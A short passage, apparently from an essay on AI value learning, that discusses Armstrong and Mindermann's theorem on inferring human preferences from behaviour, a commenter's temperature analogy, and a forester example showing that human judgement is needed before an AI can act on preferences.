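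A commenter objected that we could assign numbers to temperatures however we liked, even giving colder things higher numbers, and some things would still be hotter than others. Similarly, even if the numbers in a utility function are arbitrary, it may still be a fact that someone prefers a happy life to one of pure agony. Armstrong replied that an outside observer wouldn't have to describe us as having any particular preferences. He thinks it is enough that people can define their preferences through empathy and reflection, and that the task is to get an AI to interpret people as they interpret each other.

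The objection is strong for feelings. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, and an observer who could recognise suffering in a brain would have evidence that the theorem leaves out. But the forester will never see her wood, and no feeling of hers settles how much the wood should count against her comfort, or whether wanting it would be a mistake. Even if it is a fact that she has preferences, the AI can't act on them until somebody makes those judgements.
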